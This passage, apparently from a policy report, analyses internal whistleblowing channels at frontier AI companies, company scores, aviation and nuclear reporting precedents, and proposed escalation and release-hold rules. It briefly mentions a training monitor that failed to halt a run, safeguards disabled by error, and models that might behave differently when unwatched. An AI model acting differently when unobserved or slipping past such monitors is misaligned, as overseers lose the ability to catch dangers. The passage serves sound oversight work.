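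Publishing statistics on reports is fairly common outside AI. Sen and colleagues compared the reporting systems of 70 large companies in the Netherlands on how well they protect people who report, what procedures they follow, and whether their culture encourages people to speak up. According to the passage that AIWI quotes, 54% of the companies published statistics about their cases, usually in the annual report. Whistleblowing Monitor's *The Netherlands* reports that only 20% fully met best-practice standards. Transparency International Nederland's *Whistleblowing Frameworks 2026* (2026) is a newer edition of the same study.

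AIWI also notes that Google ranked among the bottom three in a Dutch comparison of this kind. The researchers relied on public documents for companies that did not fill in their questionnaire, so a foreign company could rank low partly because it publishes little.

A published count of reports is hard to interpret without knowing how many problems staff noticed. Suppose two AI companies each have 4,000 employees and receive 20 reports in a year. Staff at the first company noticed 25 problems and reported 80% of them, while staff at the second noticed 400 and reported 5%. The second company has 380 unreported problems, compared with 5 at the first.

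Comparing the count with an industry benchmark doesn't help much. The middle 80% of NAVEX's clients received between 0.3 and 13.6 reports per 100 employees, or 12 to 544 reports at a company of 4,000 people. An AI company could also more than double its count by changing what it records. Clients that recorded only web and telephone reports had a median of 1.06 per 100 employees, while those that also recorded conversations, emails and letters had a median of 2.36.

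The benchmark is also skewed upward for small companies. NAVEX excludes any organisation with fewer than 10 reports in the year, so a firm with 200 employees appears in the data only if it received at least 5 reports per 100 employees. A small AI developer with a normal reporting rate could therefore seem to receive unusually few reports compared with that group.

Some executives treat a low number of reports as a success. NAVEX Global's article describes compliance officers whose leadership teams aimed for zero reports. According to the article, a company can easily achieve this by not telling staff about the system or by making them uncomfortable using it. Evidence against that aim comes from Australia's corporate regulator, ASIC (2025), which reports that companies with more mature whistleblowing practices generally had more disclosures per employee. ASIC doesn't sell hotlines, so its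 finding is useful support for Stubben and Welch, though like theirs it is a correlation.

It would be a mistake to conclude that more reports are always better. Ethical Systems' *New Evidence in Favor of Active Internal Whistleblowing* acknowledges that a very large number could still be a sign of excessive misconduct. Other measures can help to tell a company with few problems from one whose staff stay silent:

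| Measure | If there are few problems | If staff stay silent |
|---|---|---|
| Anonymous staff survey | Most staff know the channel and would use it | Many don't know it or don't trust it |
| Anonymous share over time | Steady or falling | Rising |
| Follow-up by anonymous reporters | Common | Rare |
| Mix of topics | Matches the company's main risks | Important topics are missing |
| What happens to people after they report | They stay and progress normally | Many leave |
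| Problems that come to light in other ways | Few, and staff had usually reported them | Staff knew but had reported nothing |

No single measure in the table can show whether a reporting channel is adequate. A rise in anonymous reports could mean that staff fear their managers more, or that they have noticed the company protecting anonymity better. The staff survey is probably the most informative measure because it includes people who have never filed a report. The Future of Life Institute suggests that at least 70% of staff at an AI company should agree, in an anonymised survey, that they can raise safety concerns without fear. ASIC found that 58% of the companies it examined had not sought employees' feedback on their whistleblowing programme or speak-up culture in the previous year.

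The check in the last row suits AI companies especially well. When outsiders discover an incident, such as the thousands of posts that OpenAI's agents left on a German wiki, the company can find out which employees already knew and whether any had reported it. A few such checks would give a rough idea of how many problems the channel misses.

### Applying this evidence to catastrophic risk

Some of this evidence should apply to AI companies without much adjustment. A disconnected phone line blocks reports about pathogens as well as reports about expenses, and AI researchers have the same reasons as anyone else to fear their managers. If an AI company took 28 days, the typical time in NAVEX's data, to close a report that arrived 14 days before a model's release, it would finish two weeks after the release. Even reports of an imminent threat to people, animals or property took a median of 16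 days to close, although a company can act on a threat long before it closes the case.

But nobody can use this research to estimate how much a hotline reduces the risk of a catastrophe. Stubben and Welch could study fines and lawsuits because companies face so many of them. Suppose that a typical company has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe each year, and that a good hotline halves it. Researchers who followed 1,000 companies for 15 years, half of them with good hotlines, would expect about 3.75 catastrophes at the companies with good hotlines and 7.5 at the others. A gap that small could easily be due to chance, and six AI developers would need 2,500 years to provide as much data.

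Safety reports are also rare in the existing data. About half of the reports in NAVEX's database concern workplace conduct, and only 0.69% concern product quality and safety. At the typical reporting rate, a company with 4,000 employees would receive 66 reports a year, and about one every two years would concern product quality and safety. AI companies may well receive more safety reports, but they would need to count them separately, because a total for all topics would be very little evidence of how their channels handle dangerous models.

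Investigators found 69% of the product-safety reports they assessed at least partly true, compared with 32% of discrimination reports. One likely reason is that investigators can examine a faulty product, while a discrimination case often depends on someone's motives. The higher rate for product-safety reports is encouraging for a researcher who reports a skipped test, but much less relevant to one who objects to a reckless decision.

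It is less clear what it means to substantiate a report about a future danger. Suppose a researcher reports a 5% chance that a model's safeguards will fail and allow an attack that kills thousands, and the investigator agrees with that estimate. The investigator could mark the report as true because the estimate is sound, or as untrue because the safeguards will probably hold. NAVEX counts a report as substantiated if it proves "correct or partially correct", which doesn't settle which label to use. Most companies would want to hear about a 5% chance of mass death, so a good channel for such warnings might have a low substantiation rate. A company that judged its channel by that rate might discourage the reports it most needs.

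### What AI companies have disclosed

In December 2025, AIWI wrote that Anthropic had informally shared information about the use of its reporting system during a review of its Responsible Scaling Policy with the evaluator METR. No figures from that review appear to be public, so outsiders cannot tell whether staff had reported many suspected breaches or none.

Anthropic also promises in its reporting policy to check compliance through "ongoing monitoring, and both internal and external reviews". AIWI called this the first public commitment of its kind from a frontier developer, but didn't know what Anthropic would measure. Anthropic would become the first AI company to reach Level 2 on AIWI's transparency scale if it published the results.

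A company might reasonably hesitate to publish such numbers because, if staff filed only one report about the Responsible Scaling Policy in a quarter, colleagues could start guessing who sent it. Annual totals or broad ranges, such as "fewer than five", would reduce this risk and still show whether anyone uses the channel.

AIWI interviewed current and former employees and contractors of frontier AI companies, and reports that a large share did not know about or understand their company's internal system. Some suspected that a report would achieve nothing or would even be a trap. One former insider said that managers automatically learned when someone took part in training on the internal whistleblowing process. If that is accurate, it would deter people who were thinking of reporting.

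In an anonymous survey, one respondent told AIWI that "it feels uncomfortable to inquire" about the procedures. Another expected "subtle, indirect consequences" from using official channels, rather than dismissal. These answers are plausible and fit with milder forms of retaliation that are hard to prove. But AIWI does not say how many people it interviewed or surveyed, or how many worked at each company. People who agree to talk to a whistleblower organisation are also likely to be more worried than their colleagues. The answers therefore show that some staff distrust their company's channel, but not how common that distrust is.

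A larger survey may provide better evidence. AIWI developed it with Coventry University, whose ethics board approved it, for employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. Its questions cover what concerns staff are aware of, what stops them from speaking up, how their companies evaluate concerns, and which channels people use. AIWI plans to publish a report, but in June 2026 its description of the survey included no results or sample size.

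AIWI has had to balance respondents' anonymity against the need to keep out impostors. It doesn't record IP addresses, and respondents don't have to name their employer. To check that respondents are genuine, it recruits through selected routes, asks questions that only someone inside the industry could easily answer, and looks for contradictory answers. AIWI tells respondents that it collects no metadata, but also that it monitors metadata on how they complete the survey. It may mean only that it collects nothing identifying, but it should explain this to people who worry about being traced.

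AIWI says its survey will not compare or rank companies. This probably makes staff more willing to answer, since their answers can't embarrass their own employer. It also means the survey won't show whether Anthropic's staff trust their reporting channel more than OpenAI's staff trust theirs.

### The Future of Life Institute's scores

The only public scores that compare the companies assess their policies, not the use of their channels. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, rates nine companies on 29 criteria, which it draws mainly from the EU Whistleblower Directive and two sets of international guidelines. The criteria fall into five groups:

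- **Channels:** who can report, what they can report, and whether they can do so anonymously.
- **Protection:** confidentiality, and safeguards against retaliation.
- **Investigation:** independence, expertise, deadlines and appeals.
- **Governance:** training, outside audits, and measures of whether the system works.
- **AI safety:** protection for reports about matters such as breaches of a safety framework or deception of outside evaluators.

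Each criterion has a score from 0 to 10, and a company gets 0 if the institute has no information. The overall score is the average of the five group averages.

| Company | Late 2025 | July 2026 | Main evidence for the 2026 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 4.7 | 5.7 | Published policy |
| Google DeepMind | 4.9 | 5.6 | Survey answers |
| OpenAI | 4.8 | 5.4 | Published policy |
| Meta | 2.2 | 4.7 | Harassment policy and survey answers |
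| xAI | 1.0 | 1.0 | Survey answers from 2025 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.5 | 0.5 | Code of ethics |
| Mistral | Not rated | 0.5 | Statement that a policy and an anonymous channel exist |
| DeepSeek | 0.0 | 0.0 | None found |
| Z.ai | 0.0 | 0.0 | None found; skipped this part of the survey |

The scores depend heavily on what the companies told the institute. Google DeepMind has no public whistleblowing policy but scores higher than OpenAI, which has one. Meta's score more than doubled after it answered the survey, which it had not done for the previous edition. Its average for the AI safety group rose from 0 to 8, although Meta described its procedures for reporting AI risks as still in development.

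The institute also seems to have changed how it judges the same facts. Google said in the 2026 survey that nothing had changed since the previous year, but its score rose by 0.7. OpenAI's score for anonymous two-way communication fell from 10 to 0, even though the Integrity Line lets investigators exchange messages with anonymous reporters. Anthropic's score for a separate channel for complaints about senior executives fell from 7 to 0, though under its rules, reports about the Responsible Scaling Officer go to someone else.

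A single questionable score can change the ranking. Two-way communication is one of eight criteria in its group, so restoring OpenAI's 10 would raise the group average by 1.25 points and the overall score by 0.25. OpenAI would then score about 5.6, level with Google and almost level with Anthropic, so the order of the top three companies means very little.

Other scores are too generous. For example, OpenAI gets full marks for acknowledging reports within seven days and giving feedback within three months, even though its deadlines don't cover AI safety concerns.

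The wide gap between the top four companies and the other five is more meaningful, but it mostly reflects disclosure. An excellent policy could still score 0 if it was unpublished. The clearest result is that all nine companies scored 0 both for measuring whether their reporting systems work and for monitoring retaliation for at least a year after an investigation. Some may do these things privately, but none has shown the institute that it does.

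A company can also have a good written policy and still treat its critics harshly. The institute calls Meta's policy scores reasonable but says the company's enforcement of a non-disparagement agreement undermines them. Meta obtained an emergency arbitration ruling that bars Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of global public policy at Facebook, from promoting her memoir or disparaging the company, with a penalty of $50,000 for each breach. The institute's expert panel, which considered the companies' records as well as their policies, gave Meta a D+ for governance and accountability. OpenAI received a C, but the institute stopped collecting evidence in June, four months before OpenAI dismissed three of its safety staff.

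## Design features for concerns about catastrophic risk

Airlines and nuclear plants also depend on staff to report dangers that rarely end in disaster, and both industries have collected such reports for decades. AI companies could copy several features of their reporting systems, but other features depend on a powerful regulator or a very large number of reports, and AI companies have neither.

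### Aviation reports go to NASA

In December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain on its approach to Dulles airport, near Washington, and all 92 people on board died. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but nobody warned TWA's. *NASA Aviation Safety Reporting System* (Hooey, 2021) traces the origin of the American reporting system to this crash.

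The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, set up a reporting programme in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so the space agency NASA took over receiving the reports in 1976. The Aviation Safety Reporting System, or ASRS, works roughly as follows:

1. A pilot, controller, mechanic or anyone else sends NASA a report about an incident or hazard, with their name and contact details.
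2. Analysts read the report and may phone the reporter with questions.
3. NASA removes the reporter's identity and returns a dated slip as proof of filing.
4. If the danger looks urgent, NASA alerts the FAA or whoever else can fix it. Many of the other reports go into a public database without names.

Corporate hotlines let people withhold their names from the start, which makes it hard for investigators to reach them with questions. In the Aviation Safety Reporting System, NASA staff avoid this problem by asking their questions before they remove the person's name from the report.

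The FAA also rewards reporting. A pilot who unintentionally breaks a minor rule and files a report within 10 days can escape the penalty, according to *Flying*. Crimes and accidents do not qualify. *NASA ASRS Reports*, advice from the pilots' association AOPA, notes that pilots often file to get this protection. Their self-interest is useful because it brings in reports of errors that nobody else saw.

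NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) received about 400 reports a month in its early days and 106,087 in all of 2023, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*. General Aviation News' *More than 100,000 NASA Reports expected to be filed in 2023* (2023) reported that NASA expected to send about 243 alerts that year. That is one alert for roughly every 440 reports.

The system has two large weaknesses. NASA does not check whether reports are true, according to its *ASRS Database Online*, and it cannot order anyone to fix a problem. After the first crash of a Boeing 737 MAX, in October 2018, several American pilots used ASRS to criticise the aircraft's manual and their training. NASA already had their reports when a second 737 MAX crashed in March 2019.

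### Nuclear plants have their own office and a regulator nearby

Most American nuclear operators run an employee concerns programme, an office outside the reactor's management chain. A welder who thinks an inspector approved a bad weld can go to this office openly, confidentially or anonymously. The office investigates, or finds someone qualified to do so, and tells the welder the result. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission encourages these programmes but does not require them.

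The welder can also go straight to the NRC, which stations inspectors at every operating plant and can demand records, fine the operator or shut the reactor down. Federal law bans retaliation against people who use either route, including contractors' employees. The NRC receives a few hundred allegations in a typical year and refers some to the operator to investigate, usually without the reporter's name.

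Reporting to the employer and reporting to the regulator have both failed. In the 1990s George Galatis, an engineer at the Millstone nuclear plant in Connecticut, objected for years to how the plant handled spent fuel. His employer resisted, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had known about the practice for a long time. In 1996 the NRC ordered the company to hire an independent third party to oversee how it dealt with employees' concerns. By then all three of the plant's reactors were shut down, and one never restarted.

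The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had the power to shut down the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio early. Its staff drafted an order in late 2001 to shut the reactor by the end of the year for an inspection, but the agency let it run until February 2002. Workers then found that acid had eaten almost all the way through the lid of the reactor vessel. The NRC's inspector general concluded that a wish to limit the operator's costs had strongly influenced the decision to wait.

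### The 2024 review of Boeing

After the two 737 MAX crashes, which killed 346 people, Congress ordered an expert review of Boeing's safety culture. In February 2024, the panel reported that although Boeing had written policies on these matters, there was a disconnect between senior managers and other staff over safety. It also questioned whether the company's reporting systems ensured open communication without retaliation.

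The panel also examined a group of Boeing employees who check aircraft designs on the FAA's behalf. Boeing had changed their reporting lines to protect them from pressure by the managers whose aircraft they assessed. The panel found that this change reduced opportunities for retaliation but did not remove them. Similarly, moving a safety reviewer out of a product team at an AI company helps, but the company still decides the reviewer's pay and promotion.

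### What AI companies can copy

An AI company could copy NASA's sequence without any new law. An outside organisation, perhaps a university or a government laboratory, would receive the report, question the researcher, and remove the researcher's name before passing the report on. The researcher would have to trust that organisation, but not the employer.

A shared system could also carry warnings between companies, something the airlines lacked in 1974. *OpenAI「12朝元老」辞职死谏*, an article from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, describes two faults at AI companies. A monitoring system at OpenAI raised an alarm about a model in training but did not stop the run, which someone ended by hand two and a half hours later. Anthropic had switched off some of its own safeguards through a configuration error. A brief notice about either fault could have prompted other companies to check their own systems.

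Immunity for honest mistakes is another good design feature, because an engineer who forgets to run a test otherwise has a strong reason to keep quiet. A company could promise not to discipline anyone who reports their own accidental error within 10 days, with exceptions for deliberate breaches and for accidents that have already caused serious harm.

The anonymity of NASA's aviation reporting system is harder for AI companies to copy. Pilots, controllers and mechanics send NASA more than 400 reports every working day, and hundreds of crews may have flown the same difficult approach, so removing a name can hide who wrote the report. At an AI company, a manager who saw a nameless report about a skipped pathogen test might still have only a dozen suspects.

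American AI companies also have no equivalent of the NRC, so they risk much less by ignoring a report. A nuclear operator has good reason to answer a concern properly because it knows that an on-site inspector can have the reactor shut down.

Neither the aviation nor the nuclear reporting system was designed to handle concerns about a reckless decision by senior leaders. Most aviation reports describe past events, and a nuclear inspector can usually check a concern against a detailed licence. A researcher who thinks the next model is too dangerous to train has no incident to report and often can't cite a rule that training it would break.

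### David Robinson's case for nuclear standards

David Robinson led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team and the drafting of its current Preparedness Framework. He resigned in October 2026 with an essay in *The Atlantic* arguing that AI companies should operate more like nuclear plants. He wrote that OpenAI's habit of releasing a model, finding problems and then fixing them "guarantees periodic failures" (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'*, 2026). These failures grow as models become more capable, and a large enough one might leave no chance to try again.

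Robinson wants layers of backup and slow, careful planning, so that one person's mistake cannot cause a disaster. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) quotes him as writing, "AI companies don't know how – but other people do." In three and a half years at OpenAI, he could not recall meeting a colleague with practical experience of keeping aircraft flying safely, preventing reactor meltdowns or keeping the financial system stable.

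OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring. It also said it was making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage.

The comparison with nuclear power is limited because engineers know what a safe reactor looks like and how to shut one down, but there is no agreed test for whether a powerful AI model is safe. Robinson seems to accept this, because he also calls for new science to ensure that models behave safely when nobody is watching, before anyone builds much stronger ones. That science may take years, but a company can improve how it handles warnings now, using methods that other industries already understand.

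A hotline report has the same defect as the alarm that did not stop the training run if it reaches a reviewer who cannot stop anything. Somebody knows about the danger, but the release goes ahead unless a person with more authority happens to act in time.

### Who should receive and judge a report

Two general standards provide a starting point. AIWI used the first, a set of Transparency International principles, to assess OpenAI's policy. The International Organization for Standardization published the second, ISO 37002, in 2021. ISO 37002 gives non-binding guidance on how to receive, assess, address and conclude reports, and recommends trust, impartiality and protection throughout. Wim Vandekerckhove, the business ethics professor who convened the work on ISO 37002, was one of the experts who contributed to AIWI's assessment.

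Both standards are for organisations of every kind. They are a good guide to independence and confidentiality, but a company that followed them closely could still release a model before answering a warning about it.

A hotline could send concerns about catastrophic risk to someone who reports to independent directors. At OpenAI and Anthropic, a concern may stop at the executive whose decision is in dispute, or at someone who works for that executive. ISO 37002 recommends that the people who run a reporting system have direct access to the organisation's governing body. The signers of the 2024 open letter also wanted reports to reach the board.

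OpenAI could meet much of this demand by letting its Safety and Security Committee appoint, pay and dismiss an officer for safety concerns. The expense would be trivial for a company of its size. A bigger drawback is that overseeing the officer would take up the time of directors who have other jobs. An officer outside the management team might also hear less about what the company is planning.

The directors also need to understand what the officer tells them. According to 新智元, Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI, joined the board of the company's foundation and the committee in September 2026. A director with that background could question a technical report and would depend less on management's account of it.

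**Technical reviewers outside the product line.** AIWI lists the ability to evaluate technical reports among the features that separate strong policies from weak ones. The people best able to judge a test may be the ones who designed it, so a company could keep a small panel of researchers from other teams and pay a few outside experts to be on call. It would then have to give more people access to sensitive systems, and reviewers who don't know a model would need time to learn about it. Robinson's argument suggests adding someone who has investigated accidents in another industry. That person would know little about AI but might quickly notice that nobody had the authority to act on a warning.

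**Access for contractors and former staff.** A contractor may be the only person to see a dangerous answer during testing, and a former employee may feel free to describe a problem only after leaving. SB 53 does not guarantee either of them a reporting channel. The open letter called for a channel that former employees could use, and Transparency International favours wide access. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) invites reports from "any other person" as well as from the aviation industry.

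Wider access to the hotline would bring in more weak reports and some from impostors. Anonymous credentials could keep most impostors out, and a company could let a departing employee's credential work for two years. A former employee's information goes out of date, but a reviewer can quickly check whether it is still current.

### Deadlines and the power to delay a release

Existing deadlines for answering reports can fall after a model's release. A company could instead require a written answer to every open safety report about a model before releasing it.

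For a serious report that arrives 14 days before a release, the timetable might be:

| Day | Step |
|---|---|
| 2 | The officer decides whether the concern could be grave |
| 9 | Technical reviewers give their finding to the officer and the researcher |
| 11 | The researcher decides whether to appeal |
| 14 | The directors have ruled on any appeal, or the release waits |

This rule is stricter than Transparency International or ISO 37002 recommends. It would take skilled people away from other work at the busiest time, and a report on day 13 would still leave almost no time for a proper review. A model already in internal use has no release date to count from, so the company would need a fixed limit for those cases, perhaps 48 hours.

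A deadline achieves little if the company can miss it and release the model anyway. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can already halt a release under the Delaware terms, but its directors must first learn about the problem and meet. The officer could have a narrower, stated power to hold a release for up to seven days, and the committee would decide on any extension.

A seven-day delay could cost a company a great deal of money if a competitor released a similar model in the meantime, but the cost is bearable. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in autumn 2026 because the model did not meet its safety standards, according to its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, cited in KHVH's *OpenAI Safety Worker Alleges Company's Culture Is Broken* (2026). Management agreed in that case that the model was not ready, but the officer's power would matter when management thought a model was ready.

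Davis-Besse shows that people may not use such a power when the cost is high. The committee could therefore be required to give written reasons whenever it lifts a hold against its reviewers' advice. Directors are likely to think harder about their reasons if they know a court or regulator might later read them.

Letting reporters appeal to the board would protect them from a single reviewer's mistake, but OpenAI's policy does not mention appeals. AIWI includes appeals among the things a good published policy should explain. An anonymous researcher could appeal through the hotline's mailbox. To keep appeals from taking over board meetings, the company could allow one per report, limit it to two pages and accept only concerns about serious harm.

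### How readily should reviewers escalate?

An officer with these powers will sometimes escalate reports that turn out to be minor and miss others that are serious. Trying harder to avoid one of these mistakes means making more of the other.

Suppose a company receives 40 safety reports a year, of which 2 are grave. Under a sensitive rule, the officer escalates 90% of grave reports and 10% of the rest. Under a strict rule, the figures are 50% and 1%.

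| Average per year | Sensitive rule | Strict rule |
|---|---|---|
| Grave reports escalated | 1.8 | 1.0 |
| Other reports escalated | 3.8 | 0.4 |
| Total escalated | 5.6 | 1.4 |
| Share of escalated reports that are grave | 32% | 72% |
| Grave reports missed | 0.2 | 1.0 |

The strict rule looks better to the directors because most reports they receive are serious, but they would not see the one grave report that the officer misses in an average year. Under the sensitive rule, about two-thirds of escalations are false alarms, but the officer misses a grave report only once in five years.

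The better choice depends on what each mistake costs. Suppose every escalation delays a release. Let *D* be the cost of a needless delay and *M* the cost of missing a grave report. The expected cost of mistakes each year is:

- Sensitive rule: 3.8*D* + 0.2*M*
- Strict rule: 0.38*D* + 1.0*M*

The sensitive rule is better if 0.8*M* is greater than 3.42*D*, that is, if a miss is more than about 4.3 times as bad as a needless delay.

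If a delay costs $20 million, the sensitive rule is cheaper than the strict rule when the average cost of a miss, *M*, is above about $86 million. If an ignored grave report has a 10% chance of leading to $1 billion of damage, a miss costs $100 million on average. The sensitive rule then costs $96 million a year, compared with about $108 million for the strict rule. If the chance is only 5%, a miss costs $50 million on average, and the strict rule is cheaper, at about $58 million a year compared with $86 million. For a danger that could kill thousands of people, any reasonable value for *M* would be far above the $86 million threshold.

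The company may calculate differently, because it pays for the whole delay but might pay for only a small part of a catastrophe. If it expected to bear a tenth of a $100 million loss, a miss would cost it $10 million, and the strict rule would look much cheaper. An executive who counted only the company's own costs could choose the strict rule without being careless or dishonest. This is a strong reason to let directors with a duty to the public set the rule.

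The officer could instead use the sensitive rule to decide which reports get an urgent second review, and hold a release only if that review confirms the concern. Suppose the second reviewers confirm 95% of the grave reports they see and 10% of the others. They would confirm 1.71 grave reports a year (1.8 × 0.95) and 0.38 others (3.8 × 0.10). The company would catch 86% of grave reports, compared with 50% under the strict rule, with no more needless delays.

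The result depends on the second reviewers making different mistakes from the first. If both rely on the same test results or work for the same manager, they may overlook the same dangers, and the second review will add much less. This is another reason to use technical reviewers from outside the product line.

### Checking that the system works

These percentages are invented, and a real company would not know its own. If it received only two grave reports a year, it could take a decade to discover that its officer was missing half of them.

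**Test reports.** A company can learn faster how well its hotline works by submitting realistic but false reports, as Soltes did to companies as an outsider. The directors could ask an auditor to write a report about a skipped pathogen test, submit it through the hotline and record how long it takes to reach someone who can act. Transparency International and ISO 37002 both recommend reviewing a reporting system regularly, and test reports would be a demanding way to do so.

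A few tests can show that a system is broken but not that it works well. If an officer correctly escalated 9 out of 10 test reports, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 55% to nearly 100%. The tests also take up reviewers' time and could make them suspect that a real warning is another exercise. It would help to tell reviewers to treat every report as real, and to have an auditor reveal each test before it delays a release or leads to questions about a colleague.

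**Published results.** AIWI wants companies to publish the number and outcome of reports, reporters' satisfaction, appeal rates and the share of reporters who later left the company. It notes that the International Chamber of Commerce's 2022 guidelines also call for publishing measures of effectiveness. For catastrophic risk, the most useful additions would be the time to a first judgment, the number of releases delayed and the results of test reports.

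NASA can publish the reports after removing the names. An AI company usually could not, because the details would identify the researcher or reveal a weakness in a model. The company could let an outside auditor check the exact figures behind any broad ranges it publishes. AIWI has offered companies free help finding auditors.

### Objections

If a report can lead to a delayed release, people could use the hotline to block a rival's project. A researcher whose own model lost the competition for computers might send an alarming report about the winning team a week before its launch. Any delay should therefore depend on what the reviewers find, not on the report alone. A company can also discipline someone who knowingly lies, if it can identify them. But reviewers should not dismiss a report because its author might benefit. Pilots who report to NASA to avoid a penalty still supply useful information,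 and a jealous researcher may be the first to look closely enough to find a real fault.

The security objection is more serious, because directors, outside experts and auditors would all see material that could help someone steal or misuse a model. Each additional reader could leak it, so a company might reasonably refuse to send details of a failed biological safeguard to a large panel. It could give most reviewers a summary and let two or three approved experts inspect the evidence on its own systems. Mistakes are more likely with fewer experts, so some tension between secrecy and good review will remain. Nuclear plants also hold information that could help an attacker, but the NRC still lets workers take their concerns to inspectors.

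New procedures would also delay releases. The two-stage system would cause an average of 0.38 needless seven-day holds a year, or about 2.7 days of delay. Holding a release after every escalation under the sensitive rule would cause about 27 days of delay a year. A company that says its models could cause a catastrophe could hardly call 2.7 days excessive, but 27 days might lead executives to abandon the system or press the officer to escalate less.

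Competition makes even a short delay harder to accept, because a rival with no such procedure could release its model first. This is a good reason to apply the same rules to every frontier developer. It does much less to justify one company leaving its staff without a quick answer, because most of the features cost little and would delay a release only if reviewers confirmed a serious danger.
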